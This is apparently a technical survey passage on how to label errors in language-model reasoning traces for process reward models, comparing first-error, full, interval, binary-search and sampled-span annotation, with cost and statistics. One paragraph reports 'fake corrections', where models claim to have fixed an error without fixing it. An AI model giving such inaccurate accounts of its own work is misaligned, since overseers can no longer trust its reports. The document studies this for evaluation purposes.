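To find which steps an answer depends on, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, used language models to split 1,260 traces into small steps, link each step to the earlier ones it relies on, and judge whether the reasoning was correct. In the three reasoning models they studied, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no link to the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

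These figures are rough. When the researchers checked 153 flagged errors by hand, 61% were clearly errors, 19% were somewhat wrong and 20% weren't errors. The models' links also matched human ones only moderately well, and a missing link makes an error look harmless.

The models checked an intermediate result 19.1 times per trace and a complete answer 6.1 times. When they explicitly corrected a step, a judge model rated the original right 64% of the time and the replacement right 84% of the time. By those ratings, the corrections helped on average, but most of the corrected steps were already right. Annotators therefore can't treat "wait, that's wrong" as proof of an earlier error.

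### Exploration and false claims

Before labeling past the first error, annotators need to know what counts as an error in a trace that tries out ideas. Under the rule that came out of the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, it is not an error for a model to propose an approach, test it, find it inadequate and drop it. A false claim made along the way is an error, even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. For example, a model that misapplies conservation of energy has made an error even if it then drops the approach, and so has a model that rejects an approach because of faulty algebra.

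If steps 5 to 7 of the example try to count case by case, and step 7 drops the plan because there are too many cases, the first-error label stays at step 12. If step 6 miscounts the cases, the label moves to step 6, even though no later step uses that number. A false remark is also an error, even if it is irrelevant. A plausible statement isn't an error just because its justification is incomplete.

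Lee and colleagues point out that deliberate assumptions need separate treatment. A proof by contradiction starts from a statement the model expects to be false, and a case analysis assumes one possibility at a time. These two patterns accounted for 41.9% of the assumptions in Lee and colleagues' traces. An annotator can sensibly judge steps in these arguments by whether they follow from the assumption.

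*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule for exploration. A language model first compresses the trace to the steps that influence the final answer, and a second pass looks for errors only in what remains. In the example, this would remove the double count and put the first error at step 33. The rule suits the paper's purpose of predicting wrong answers, whereas the physics study's purpose was to judge whether the argument was sound. Compression would also give the annotator less to read, but the annotator would never see an error that the compressing model left out or tidied up. A dataset that mixed the two rules could place the first error of the same trace at two points 21 steps apart.

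### Rules for the steps after an error

Yang and colleagues provide a convention for labeling steps after the first error, which first-error labeling lacks. Under *error propagation*, a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it corrects the earlier error or starts a new, error-free approach. These rules reproduce the example's full labels.

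The paper includes an 11-step trace that compares runners' speeds. At step 5 the model divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. It uses that number to rank the runners in steps 6 and 7. At step 8 it rechecks its calculations but accepts the wrong one, and it finds the mistake only when it checks again at step 9. Steps 5 to 8 are therefore incorrect and the other seven are correct. A first-error label would leave the last six steps unlabeled, including three correct ones.

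The rules are less clear about steps unrelated to the error. In the paper's main text, propagation applies only to steps that build on the error. The prompt for the labeling model omits this condition, so any later step counts as incorrect unless it corrects the error or introduces a new idea. In the PRM800K record about 20!, the main text gives no reason to reject the sound factoring, but a model following the prompt might reject it.

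Under the prompt's third rule, the last step is correct only if its answer matches the answer key. The last label is therefore an outcome label, which affects how to interpret the paper's results.

### PRMs on self-correcting solutions

Yang and colleagues first tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct. The solutions in the other contained an error that the model later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solution correct.

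| PRM | Every step correct | Error followed by self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

All three PRMs rejected more solutions when the model had recovered from an error. This doesn't show that first-error labels are the cause, because MathShepherd, which had the largest drop, was trained on sampled continuations instead. The self-correcting solutions were probably also longer and harder, which may explain some of the rejections. And a PRM meant to certify whole proofs should reject a solution that contains an error, even if the error is later corrected.

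The researchers then trained their own 7B PRM on 1.7 million samples that OpenAI's o1 had labeled under the new rules, and tested it on 800 solutions with step labels. In the table, precision is the share of accepted steps that were correct, recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM accepted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
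| Trained on the new labels | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |

An F1 of 0.758 may be no better than accepting every step. Another PRM in the comparison accepted 99.4% of correct steps at a precision of 0.613, so at most 62% of the test steps were correct. If the true share is close to 62%, accepting every step would give an F1 of about 0.76. The PRM trained on PRM800K clearly accepts too many wrong steps, which is plausible because its training data had no labels for steps that build on an error.

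The labeling rules still may not explain all of the difference between 0.828 and 0.758. PRM800K has human labels on GPT-4 solutions, while the new PRM was trained on machine labels for longer traces from the same model that wrote the test solutions. The test labels, which o1 helped produce, also follow the new rules. Human reviewers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels and explanations, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. But the reviewers saw each label and its explanation before judging it, so they might have agreed less often if they had labeled the solutions independently.

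### The same traces with the later labels removed

One experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the labels after the first error. In a second version of the data, Yang and colleagues kept the traces and the labeler the same but removed those labels. In a third, they also added traces until the number of labels matched the original. The table shows how often each PRM picked a correct solution on 500 MATH problems.

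| Solutions to choose from | First-error labels, same traces | First-error labels, extra traces | Labels on all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| 16 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

On the same traces, labels after the first error added between 0.2 and 2.2 points. With extra traces, first-error labels did at least as well as labels on all steps in three of the four rows. Labels on all steps also did better on the 2024 AIME, but only by one or two problems out of 30. So a label after the first error was worth about as much as a label on another trace for choosing among finished solutions.

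Even this small gain may have little to do with self-correction. The PRM ranks solutions by the score of their last step, and under the third rule that step's label is an outcome label. Cutting the labels at the first error removes the outcome label from most failed solutions, so the truncated PRMs lost much of their direct training on what the test measures.

This experiment comes close to the missing comparison of first-error and full labels on the same traces, but it tests only selection among finished solutions. Human step labels helped least with that task in Gan and colleagues' work. Yang and colleagues don't report step-level F1 for the truncated versions. Those scores would show whether the later labels help a PRM recognize repairs and second errors.

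### Self-correction in automatic labels

Self-correction also distorts labels based on sampled continuations, because a continuation that fixes the double count makes step 12 of the example look correct. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether each successful continuation had corrected the step being labeled, and counted those that had as failures.

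With a small judge model, the filter raised F1 against PRM800K's human labels by 3 to 16 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The filtered labels still matched the human ones only 67% to 69% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that two models used to write continuations gave the same label to 79% of steps and agreed less often on longer solutions.

### Designs between first-error and full labeling

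In DeltaBench (He et al.), annotators judged every section of a trace. If a section contained an error, they recorded the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. For every section, they also noted whether it introduced a new strategy, whether it helped to reach the right answer, and whether it contained a reflection. If it did, they recorded where the reflection began and whether it was correct.

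Suppose the 40-step example has eight sections of five steps. The annotator marks four sections as wrong, with first errors at steps 12, 16, 33 and 36, and records the reflection at step 20. The labels now include both original errors and the repair. The 12 other steps that follow a first error within their section get no label.

DeltaBench cost about $15 per trace, and each trace had three annotators and two junior reviewers. At $20 an hour, the rate Ma and colleagues assumed for agent logs, $15 pays for 45 minutes of work, or 15 minutes per annotator with nothing left for the reviewers. Reading an average DeltaBench trace takes about 14 minutes, so either the pay was below $20 an hour or the annotators worked very quickly.

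**Separating new errors from inherited ones.** Lee and colleagues label each step as correct, a direct error or a propagated error, using categories from earlier work by Mukherjee and colleagues. A direct error is a wrong step whose premises are all correct, and a propagated error follows correctly from a wrong step. In the example, steps 12 and 33 are direct errors, 14 steps are propagated errors and 24 are correct. A project team can then count 16 errors under the strict rule or 2 under "error carried forward" without relabeling, so it doesn't have to choose a rule in advance.

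Human annotators would have to judge all 40 steps and decide whether the error in each of the 16 wrong ones is new. Lee and colleagues gave this job to a model and showed it only the question and the steps within two links of the one it was judging. Building the links with language models cost about $2 per trace.

Annotators could save labor by skimming after each error until the trace corrects it, then judging steps closely again. No project covered here has used this method to save labor on reasoning traces. In the example, the annotator would record an error at step 12, a repair at step 20 and another error at step 33. Under the propagation and cessation rules, those three numbers are enough to reconstruct all 40 labels.

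Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, kept similar records for 1,259 runs of agents that used computers and the web. The records mark the step where each of the 1,403 errors started, the step where the agent recovered, if it did, and the step where it noticed the problem, if that was visible. An error that returns after a recovery gets a new record. The agents recovered from 725 errors, and each agent's recovery rate was between 33% and 66%. The example's pattern, in which an agent recovers from one error before making another, was common and occurred in 613 pairs of errors.

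However, the study did not test the labor saving. Two models drafted the records, and three researchers checked every one, rereading the whole run whenever the models disagreed. The results also suggest that skimming would miss some recoveries, because 172 of the 725 (24%) had no visible moment when the agent noticed its error. An annotator looking for "wait" or "let me recheck" would miss these.

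Other corrections are announced but don't fix the error. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts that told models about an error in their reasoning. Within a model's first solution, 67.1% of the responses corrected the error and 32.4% were fake corrections. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals were dominant. An annotator who resumes labeling after a correction therefore has to check whether it fixed the error.

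The table estimates the work on the example if skimming a step takes a quarter as long as judging it.

| Design | Steps judged | Steps skimmed | Time relative to full labeling | Later events on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 12 | 0 | 30% | None |
| Resume after a correction | 26 | 14 | 74% | Repair and second error |
| Judge eight sections | 28 | 12 | 78% | Repair and second error |
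| Full labeling | 40 | 0 | 100% | Repair and second error |
| Correct, direct error or propagated error | 40 | 0 | Slightly over 100% | Repair and second error, with inherited errors marked |

The section estimate leaves out the time for explanations, corrections and DeltaBench's other questions. If skimming takes half as long as judging, the figure for resuming after a correction rises to 83%.

Resuming saves even less on long traces by models that recover quickly. If each sound step has a chance $h$ of being followed by a new error, and each step in error has a chance $c$ of being followed by a repair, the share of the trace that builds on an error settles at

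$$\frac{h}{h+c}$$

With a 2% error rate per step and repairs after eight steps on average ($c = 1/8$), about 14% of steps fall between an error and its repair. The annotator can skim only those steps, so a 469-step trace takes about 90% as long as full labeling, compared with 11% if the annotator stops at the first error. Resuming after each repair finds about eight new errors instead of one, but takes about eight times as long. The annotator could find as many errors in the same time by starting new traces, so the main benefit of resuming is the record of repairs.

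### How much of the later text is worth reading

Much of what follows an error may not be worth annotating. In DeltaBench, whose traces came from models of late 2024 and early 2025, about 67.8% of reflections were useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer, and 27% of sections were redundant. The share of useless reflections is probably lower in ordinary traces, because He and colleagues selected traces that were likely to contain errors, and a reflection can hardly lead to the right answer in a trace that ends with a wrong one.

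DeltaBench also suggests that labeling only the first error may be enough to rank graders. He et al. scored seven models on finding the first error and on finding all the wrong sections. The two rankings were nearly the same. Only DeepSeek-R1 moved by more than one place, from third on all errors to fifth on first errors.

More recent measurements also find a lot of repetition. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) reports that, of 4,355 steps Qwen3-8B wrote on the 2024 AIME, 48.8% were labeled repetitive, 24.1% irrelevant and 27.1% informative. A step counted as repetitive if a later step made the same point more completely or decisively, so an annotator who stops early may read the rough version of an argument and miss the better one.

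Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight reasoning models do after they first reach a possible answer. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. These reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

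These results don't conflict with the frequent mid-trace checks that Lee and colleagues found, because Kang and colleagues count only what comes after a first answer. They wouldn't count the repair at step 20 of the example, since the trace doesn't propose an answer until step 40. Together, the two studies suggest reading closely up to the first proposed answer and then checking only whether the answer changes. A language model could mark the first answer, since human reviewers accepted 94% of the candidate answers that Kang and colleagues' extractor found. Reading this way would remove between a sixth and nearly half of the close reading on their traces, but it wouldn't reduce the close reading in the 40-step example.

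## Checking at fixed intervals and by binary search

Annotators can also judge a trace only at chosen positions. A project can fix these positions in advance, such as every tenth step, or use each verdict to choose the next position, as in binary search. Either way, the 40-step example needs three to six verdicts instead of 40. Binary search has saved much computation in automated checking, but it probably saves people little or no reading. It can also identify the wrong error in traces where the model corrects its own mistakes.

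### A label every k steps

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) formally defines interval labeling. In *k-step supervision*, a trace of $H$ steps has an outcome label plus labels on steps $k$, $2k$, $3k$ and so on. Each step label covers the validity of that step only. With $k = 1$ this is nearly full labeling, and once $k$ reaches $H$ only the outcome label remains.

With $k = 10$, annotators check the example at steps 10, 20 and 30. The result depends on whether they judge each step alone or the whole prefix.

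| Position | Is this step correct? | Are all steps so far correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | No |
| 30 | Yes | No |

The single-step labels miss both errors. The double count affects only steps 12 to 19 and the multiplication error only steps 33 to 40, so the dataset would contain three steps labeled correct and a wrong answer. This is partly bad luck, since labels on steps 5, 15, 25 and 35 would have caught both. If the starting point is random, checking every $k$ steps catches a stretch of $L$ wrong steps with probability $L/k$ (or always, if $L \ge k$), which is 80% for each stretch here. Under the "error carried forward" rule, each error occupies a single step, so the chance falls to 10%.

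Judging the prefix does catch the first error and places it somewhere in steps 11 to 20. But the annotator has to read 20 steps, eight more than under the stop-at-first rule, and the label is less precise. With a final check at step 40, prefix labels distinguish only five cases (a first error in one of four blocks, or no error), so they carry at most 2.3 bits, compared with 5.4 for an exact position. An annotator who has read closely enough to reject a prefix usually knows which step is wrong, so there is little reason not to record it.

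### How far apart the checks can be

Emadi's theory concerns learning from many traces: how many does it take to tell whether a given step $t$ went right or wrong, if the only labels come later? Let $\Delta^2$ measure how much the state of the reasoning differs between the two cases just after step $t$. Each later step lets at most a share $\eta < 1$ of that difference through. With outcome labels alone, telling the cases apart with a total error probability of at most $\varepsilon$ requires

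$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

traces, a number that grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end. Solving for the distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, roughly the farthest back that $n$ traces could reach:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

A check at step $u$ reduces the distance for an earlier step $t$ from $H-t$ to $u-t$, so the hardest step to evaluate is the one at the start of the longest gap between checks. If $\eta$ is the same throughout, even spacing is best, and $m$ checks leave a longest gap of $\lceil H/(m+1) \rceil$ steps. If $\eta$ varies, Emadi's rule is to place each check as late as the sample size allows, which puts more checks where the signal fades fastest. The gaps need to be shorter if the checkers make mistakes.

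Emadi works through an invented language-model example with three states ("on track", "minor error" and "fatal error"), $\eta = 0.7$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$. With a million traces, the horizon is about 32 steps, so a 40-step trace would need one check in the middle. With 1,000 traces, the horizon is about 13 steps, so the same trace would need three checks, at steps 10, 20 and 30.

These figures rule out wider spacing, but the recommended spacing may still fail, because $\eta$ is only an upper bound on how much of the signal survives. The proof also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Emadi points out that this always holds if the state is detailed enough, but for a model that rereads its earlier work, the state may have to include most of the trace. Emadi leaves estimating $\eta$ from data to future work. The only test of spacing used an artificial 20-step chain, where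 three evenly spaced checks had a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three uneven schedules.

The advice fits human annotation poorly for two reasons. First, it assumes that each check shows the current state of the reasoning, and a repaired error no longer appears in that state. Once step 20 has corrected the total, only a check between steps 12 and 19 could find the double count at step 12. Second, Emadi's budget counts every check equally, but a person who has to read all the steps leading up to each check reads as much for one check at step 30 as for three at steps 10, 20 and 30.

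### The binary search procedure

Evenly spaced checks ignore what earlier checks have found. Binary search uses each verdict to halve the range in which the first error can lie. For a trace known to contain an error, it works like this:

1. Start with two prefixes: the empty one, which is sound, and the whole trace, which is faulty.
2. Judge the prefix that ends halfway between them.
3. If it is sound, it replaces the sound prefix. If it is faulty, it replaces the faulty one.
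4. Repeat until the two differ by one step. That step is the first error.

Since $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$, six verdicts are always enough for 40 steps. In the example, the annotator would judge the prefixes ending at steps 20 (faulty), 10 (sound), 15 (faulty), 12 (faulty) and 11 (sound), finding the first error at step 12 after five verdicts. Nine verdicts are enough for a 469-step trace.

The method works only if a prefix that has gone wrong stays wrong. This is true by definition when each check tests whether all the steps so far are correct, but not necessarily when it tests whether the trace can still reach the right answer, as automated checks usually do.

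### OmegaPRM and adaptive search

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, the best-known automated version of this search, to label training data. At each midpoint, a language model writes eight completions of the prefix, called rollouts. If at least one reaches the right answer, the prefix counts as sound and the search moves later. Otherwise it moves earlier. With $k$ rollouts per test and $M$ steps, this takes about $k \log_2 M$ rollouts instead of the $kM$ needed to test every step. The method needs a known answer, and Luo and colleagues describe it "assuming no false positives or negatives".

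They also ignored line breaks and aimed to cut each solution into about 16 pieces, so the search locates an error only to within one piece. They saved all the rollouts and searched some of the failed ones too, preferring those that began from a prefix with a high success rate. With the same computing budget, they got 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Binary search accounts for only a factor of four in this 75-fold gain, because it finds one piece among 16 in four tests instead of 16. Most of the rest presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

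Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner measurement in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. In 22,000 wrong solutions, they found that the first error tends to come earlier when the problem is harder. Their adaptive search therefore starts a quarter of the way through the trace on hard problems and three quarters of the way through on easy ones. They judge difficulty by how well rollouts do from the problem alone. They sample between 16 and 72 rollouts, stopping once at least ten succeed, while the other two methods in the table always use 48. The table shows how much computation each method needed to locate the first error in the same 800 wrong solutions.

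| Method | Prefixes tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order from the beginning | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Binary search cut the number of tests by 38%, from 5.3 per solution when testing in order to 3.3, and cut the tokens by 45%. The adaptive starting point removed only another 3% of the tests, so almost all of the adaptive version's remaining savings come from taking fewer rollouts. These solutions averaged ten steps, which limits how much binary search can save. It should save much more on traces with hundreds of steps.

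Sun and colleagues trained one PRM on 50,000 of their labels and another on PRM800K. When each PRM chose among 128 solutions, the first did slightly better on solutions from two models and slightly worse on those from a third. On ProcessBench, the first PRM scored 35.5 and the second 41.1. PRM800K is 16 times larger, so the gap may reflect the amount of data rather than the accuracy of the labels.

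### Errors in the rollout test

A faulty prefix can pass the test because the model that continues it may fix the mistake. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that new attempts from clean prefixes succeeded two to four times as often as those from prefixes containing an error. If rollouts from a clean prefix succeed 60% of the time, that ratio implies a success rate of 15% to 30% from a faulty one. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts from the faulty prefix succeeds is then 73% to 94%, so the prefix will usually count as sound under OmegaPRM's rule.

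Sun and colleagues use a stricter rule for this reason. They reject a prefix if its success score is at most half the bare problem's score. If the bare problem also has a 60% success rate, the rule would reject the faulty prefix, given enough rollouts to measure the rates well.

A sound prefix can also fail. If rollouts from it succeed 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight will fail. The search then continues in the wrong half and never returns. On a problem the model can't solve, every prefix fails and the search labels the first step as the error. *ReARTeR* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system that answers questions using retrieved documents, reduces this problem by searching only where some but not all rollouts from the question succeed. If none succeed, it switches to a stronger model, and it discards the question if that doesn't help.

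### Self-correction sends the search to the wrong error

In the 40-step example, even perfectly reliable rollouts lead to the wrong step. By the end of step 20 the trace has restored the right total, so rollouts from there succeed and the search moves later:

| Test | Prefix ends at step | Rollouts | Range still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Succeed | 21–40 |
| 2 | 30 | Succeed | 31–40 |
| 3 | 35 | Fail | 31–35 |
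| 4 | 32 | Succeed | 33–35 |
| 5 | 33 | Fail | 33 |

The search returns step 33 and never tests a position before step 20. An adaptive start at step 10 or step 30 gives the same result, because rollouts succeed from both. The stricter threshold doesn't help either, since the prefix ending at step 20 is as good a starting point as one with no errors. A PRM trained on this result would learn that steps 12 to 19 are correct.

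Step 33 is still a reasonable answer if the question is which mistake made the trace's final answer wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* asks for the first false step instead, because deciding which error mattered most would require a second, less reliable judgment.

Measurements on long traces confirm that success rates can recover. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ran rollouts from roughly every second step of traces that two Qwen3 models wrote for hard mathematics problems. Some prefixes with no successful rollouts were followed by prefixes with clearly higher success rates. Some of these recoveries are probably noise from small samples rather than repairs.

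Their solution is to replace the success rate $V_t$ at each step with the best rate at that step or any later one:

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

This value can never rise as the trace goes on, so it falls to 0.1 or below at a single point, which Subhnil and colleagues define as the step where the trace became unrecoverable. In the example, it would be step 33, or step 34 if they tested only even steps. The definition removes the ambiguity, but calculating $V_t^*$ requires rates for the later prefixes, which gives up most of what binary search saves. In more than half of the wrong traces, the value was already 0.1 or below before the first step, so there was no such step.

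### Why the saving doesn't carry over to people

The computation needed for automated checking depends mainly on the number of tests, because nobody has to read the rollouts, but a human annotator's work depends on the number of steps read. If the first mistake is at step 12, an annotator who reads forward can stop there, while one using binary search has to read 20 steps to judge the prefix ending at step 20. An annotator who rejects that prefix has already seen the mistake, so the four remaining tests add nothing. If the first 20 steps are sound, the next test is at step 30, and the annotator keeps reading.

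For a careful reader, binary search therefore means reading forward and stopping later than necessary. If the first error is equally likely to be at any of the 40 steps, reading forward until the error takes 20.5 steps on average, while reading to the first midpoint that reveals it takes about 27.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of binary search on the Who&When agent logs. GPT-4o read the whole log, judged which half contained the decisive mistake, then read only that half and judged again. Reading a log, then half of it, then a quarter and so on adds up to about two full readings. On the longer logs, the search did use about twice as many tokens as a single reading (34,659 per log against 17,106).

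| Method | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% | 7.9% |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The short-log figures are for a judge that had the correct answer to the task, and the longer-log figures average the results with and without it. Binary search was nearly as accurate as step-by-step judging and used 40% of the tokens, so it is a reasonable way to save tokens when the judge is a model. But a person using binary search would have to read the log about twice, and none of the methods was accurate enough to replace a person.

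No published study appears to have tested binary search with human annotators. A literature search found only related designs, such as the in-order judging used by Tyen and colleagues and the model-proposed regions in *SearchAuditor*.

### When people could use it

Binary search could save human work if annotators can check a step without reading the ones before it. When a trace tracks shuffled objects, for instance, a program can calculate the right arrangement after every swap, and the annotator only has to compare one line with the program's answer at each check. Nine comparisons would then locate the error in a 469-step trace, if the trace stays wrong after the error. Programmers search a project's history for the change that broke a test in the same way, because they can run any version without reading the earlier ones.

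A reference solution with intermediate totals could serve the same purpose for the counting problem if the model took the same approach. Comparing totals would miss faulty reasoning behind a correct total. The search would also still go wrong on the example, because the total at step 20 matches the reference and the search moves on to step 33.

Combining the two designs in this section would reduce that risk. If the annotator first checks the totals at steps 5, 15, 25 and 35, they are right, wrong, right and wrong, so the trace must have recovered and then failed again. A binary search between steps 5 and 15 then finds the error at step 12 in three comparisons, and another between steps 25 and 35 finds the one at step 33 in three more. This takes ten comparisons in total, but it works only because the first four happened to include a step in each faulty stretch. Checks at steps 10, 20 and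 30 would have missed the double count again.

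## Spot checks of sampled spans

Checks at fixed positions can miss the same kind of error in trace after trace. Drawing the positions at random avoids this. With little annotation effort, random spot checks can estimate how often a set of traces goes wrong, but they are a poor way to find the error in one particular trace. If a model picks the positions instead, annotators find more errors per hour, but the error rate they measure is too high unless someone corrects for how the model chose the spans.

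### The chance of hitting an error

Suppose a trace has $T$ steps, $E$ of them wrong, and an annotator judges $m$ different steps drawn at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong step is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{T-E}{m}}{\binom{T}{m}}$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only correct steps.

In the 40-step example, 16 steps are wrong under the strict rule, so eight random steps include at least one of them 99% of the time. But only steps 12 and 33 introduce an error, and eight random steps include at least one of those only 36% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the annotator would have to judge 27 of the 40 steps. If a trace has a single wrong step, the chance of finding it by sampling $m$ of $T$ steps is $m/T$, so eight random steps from a 469-step trace would find it 1.7% of the time.

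Random samples of steps from agent runs are also more likely to include some error than the critical one. Qi and colleagues had people judge every step of 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381 wrong steps among 1,373, or between seven and eight per run, but only one step per run was critical to the failure. In a run of 27 steps with eight wrong ones, a random sample of eight steps would include at least one error 97% of the time and the critical one 30% of the time.

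These figures assume that the sampled steps are scattered over the trace, but annotators would usually rather read a continuous span. If a project cuts the example into five blocks of eight steps and picks one at random, the chance of hitting a wrong step falls from 99% to 60%, because wrong steps cluster and only three of the five blocks contain any. A block is slightly more likely than scattered steps to include at least one of the two steps that introduce an error (40% against 36%), because a scattered sample sometimes includes both.

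### What a reader of an isolated span can see

The 99% figure also assumes that the annotator recognizes an inherited error. If step 15 correctly adds a new group to the inflated total, someone who reads only steps 14 to 18 sees sound arithmetic and marks the step correct. A reader of isolated spans therefore unintentionally applies the "error carried forward" rule, and the example's measured error rate drops from 40% to 5%. The measured rate may be even lower, because the multiplication error at step 33 is visible on its own, but spotting the double count at step 12 requires knowing which groups the model has already counted.

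The annotation guide for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models fail on familiar puzzles, has a separate label for "cascading" errors. Annotators may use it only when a step's premise directly inherits a faulty conclusion from an earlier step, so they must read the earlier step to apply it. Under the guide, annotators also mark an error when they are unsure. This rule is reasonable for catching errors, but it would raise an estimated error rate.

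A few surrounding steps may not be enough context. In *ARBOR*'s example, a logic puzzle, step 90 contradicts an assumption the model made at step 66. When annotators judged whether the model had abandoned a promising approach, the researchers also showed them the chain of earlier results, because the text alone was rarely enough to decide.

A sampled span can also include an error but leave out the later steps that determine whether it affects the final answer. Of the 331 errors that Qi and colleagues didn't count as critical, the agents later repaired 61.9%. Lee and colleagues examined why so many wrong steps don't affect the final answer. In 40.0% of cases the model switched to a different strategy, in 33.3% it explicitly corrected the step, and in 10% it rejected an assumption the step relied on. So even an accurate step error rate is a poor guide to how many answers are wrong.

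Annotators can recover the missing context by reading from the beginning to the last sampled step. On average, that step is number

$$\frac{m(T+1)}{m+1}$$

which is 36.4 for eight random steps out of 40. The annotator then makes 80% fewer judgments but reads only 9% less text.

### Estimating an error rate

Estimation needs far fewer checks than detection, because nobody has to find any particular error. If annotators judge one random step from each of $n$ traces and a share $p$ turn out to be wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

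$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 checks and an error rate of 5%, the margin is 2.1 percentage points. It barely depends on the length or number of traces.

Judging only one step per trace wastes the reading that leads up to it, but several steps from one trace tell the project less than the same number from different traces, because errors cluster. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts on two steps of the same trace, then $m$ steps from one trace are worth

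$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent checks. The table assumes 40-step traces, $\rho = 0.2$, and an annotator who reads up to the last sampled step and takes a quarter as long to skim a step as to judge it. The unit of time is one judgment.

| Steps judged per trace | Steps read, including those judged | Time per trace | Worth in independent checks | Independent checks per 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
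| 1 | 20.5 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 17 |
| 4 | 32.8 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 8 | 36.4 | 15.1 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 4.5 | 11 |

Judging four to eight steps per trace gives about twice as much information per hour as full labeling, but this depends on how strongly verdicts cluster within a trace. If $\rho$ were below about 0.03, full labeling would give more information per hour than judging eight steps, because every step the annotator read would contribute a nearly independent verdict. I expect real values to be well above that under the strict rule, where one mistake can make a whole run of steps wrong, but a pilot with full labels would show whether they are.

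### When the checks find nothing

A clean spot check doesn't mean that there are no errors. If a share $p$ of steps is wrong, $n$ independent checks find nothing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

since $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. After 100 clean checks, a project can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%.

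*CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) contains 1,389 short reasoning traces that a language model extracted from scientific papers, with a supporting quotation for each step. Bouras checked 678 steps in 150 randomly drawn traces and found no fabricated ones. If the steps were independent, the upper bound on the fabrication rate would be 3/678, or 0.44% of steps. But a model that misreads a paper may well fabricate several steps at once, so it is safer to calculate the bound per trace, which means up to 3/150, or 2%, of traces could contain a fabricated step. Both bounds assume that the annotator notices every fabrication, and they double if one person working alone notices only half.

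A clean spot check is very weak evidence that a single trace is correct. Suppose an annotator checks eight random steps from a 40-step trace and finds no errors. A trace with 11 wrong steps would pass this check 5.6% of the time, so the annotator can't rule out 11 wrong steps at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Random halves of summaries

The best evidence on partial checking comes from a study of summaries. For *LONGEVAL* (2023), Krishna, Bransom and colleagues had people check 120 summaries, most about 200 words long, of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three annotators judged whether each clause was faithful to the source, and a summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. The researchers then simulated partial checking by discarding a random part of each annotator's finished judgments.

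Scores based on half of the judgments had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. Kendall's correlation measures how often two sets of scores put pairs of summaries in the same order. Without ties, these values mean that 89% to about 94% of pairs keep their order. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. That increase is acceptable for many purposes, because scoring clauses had reduced the standard deviation to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, from 14.0 when annotators rated the whole summary at once. On the biomedical articles, however, annotators who kept 30% or less of their judgments disagreed more than those who gave a single overall rating.

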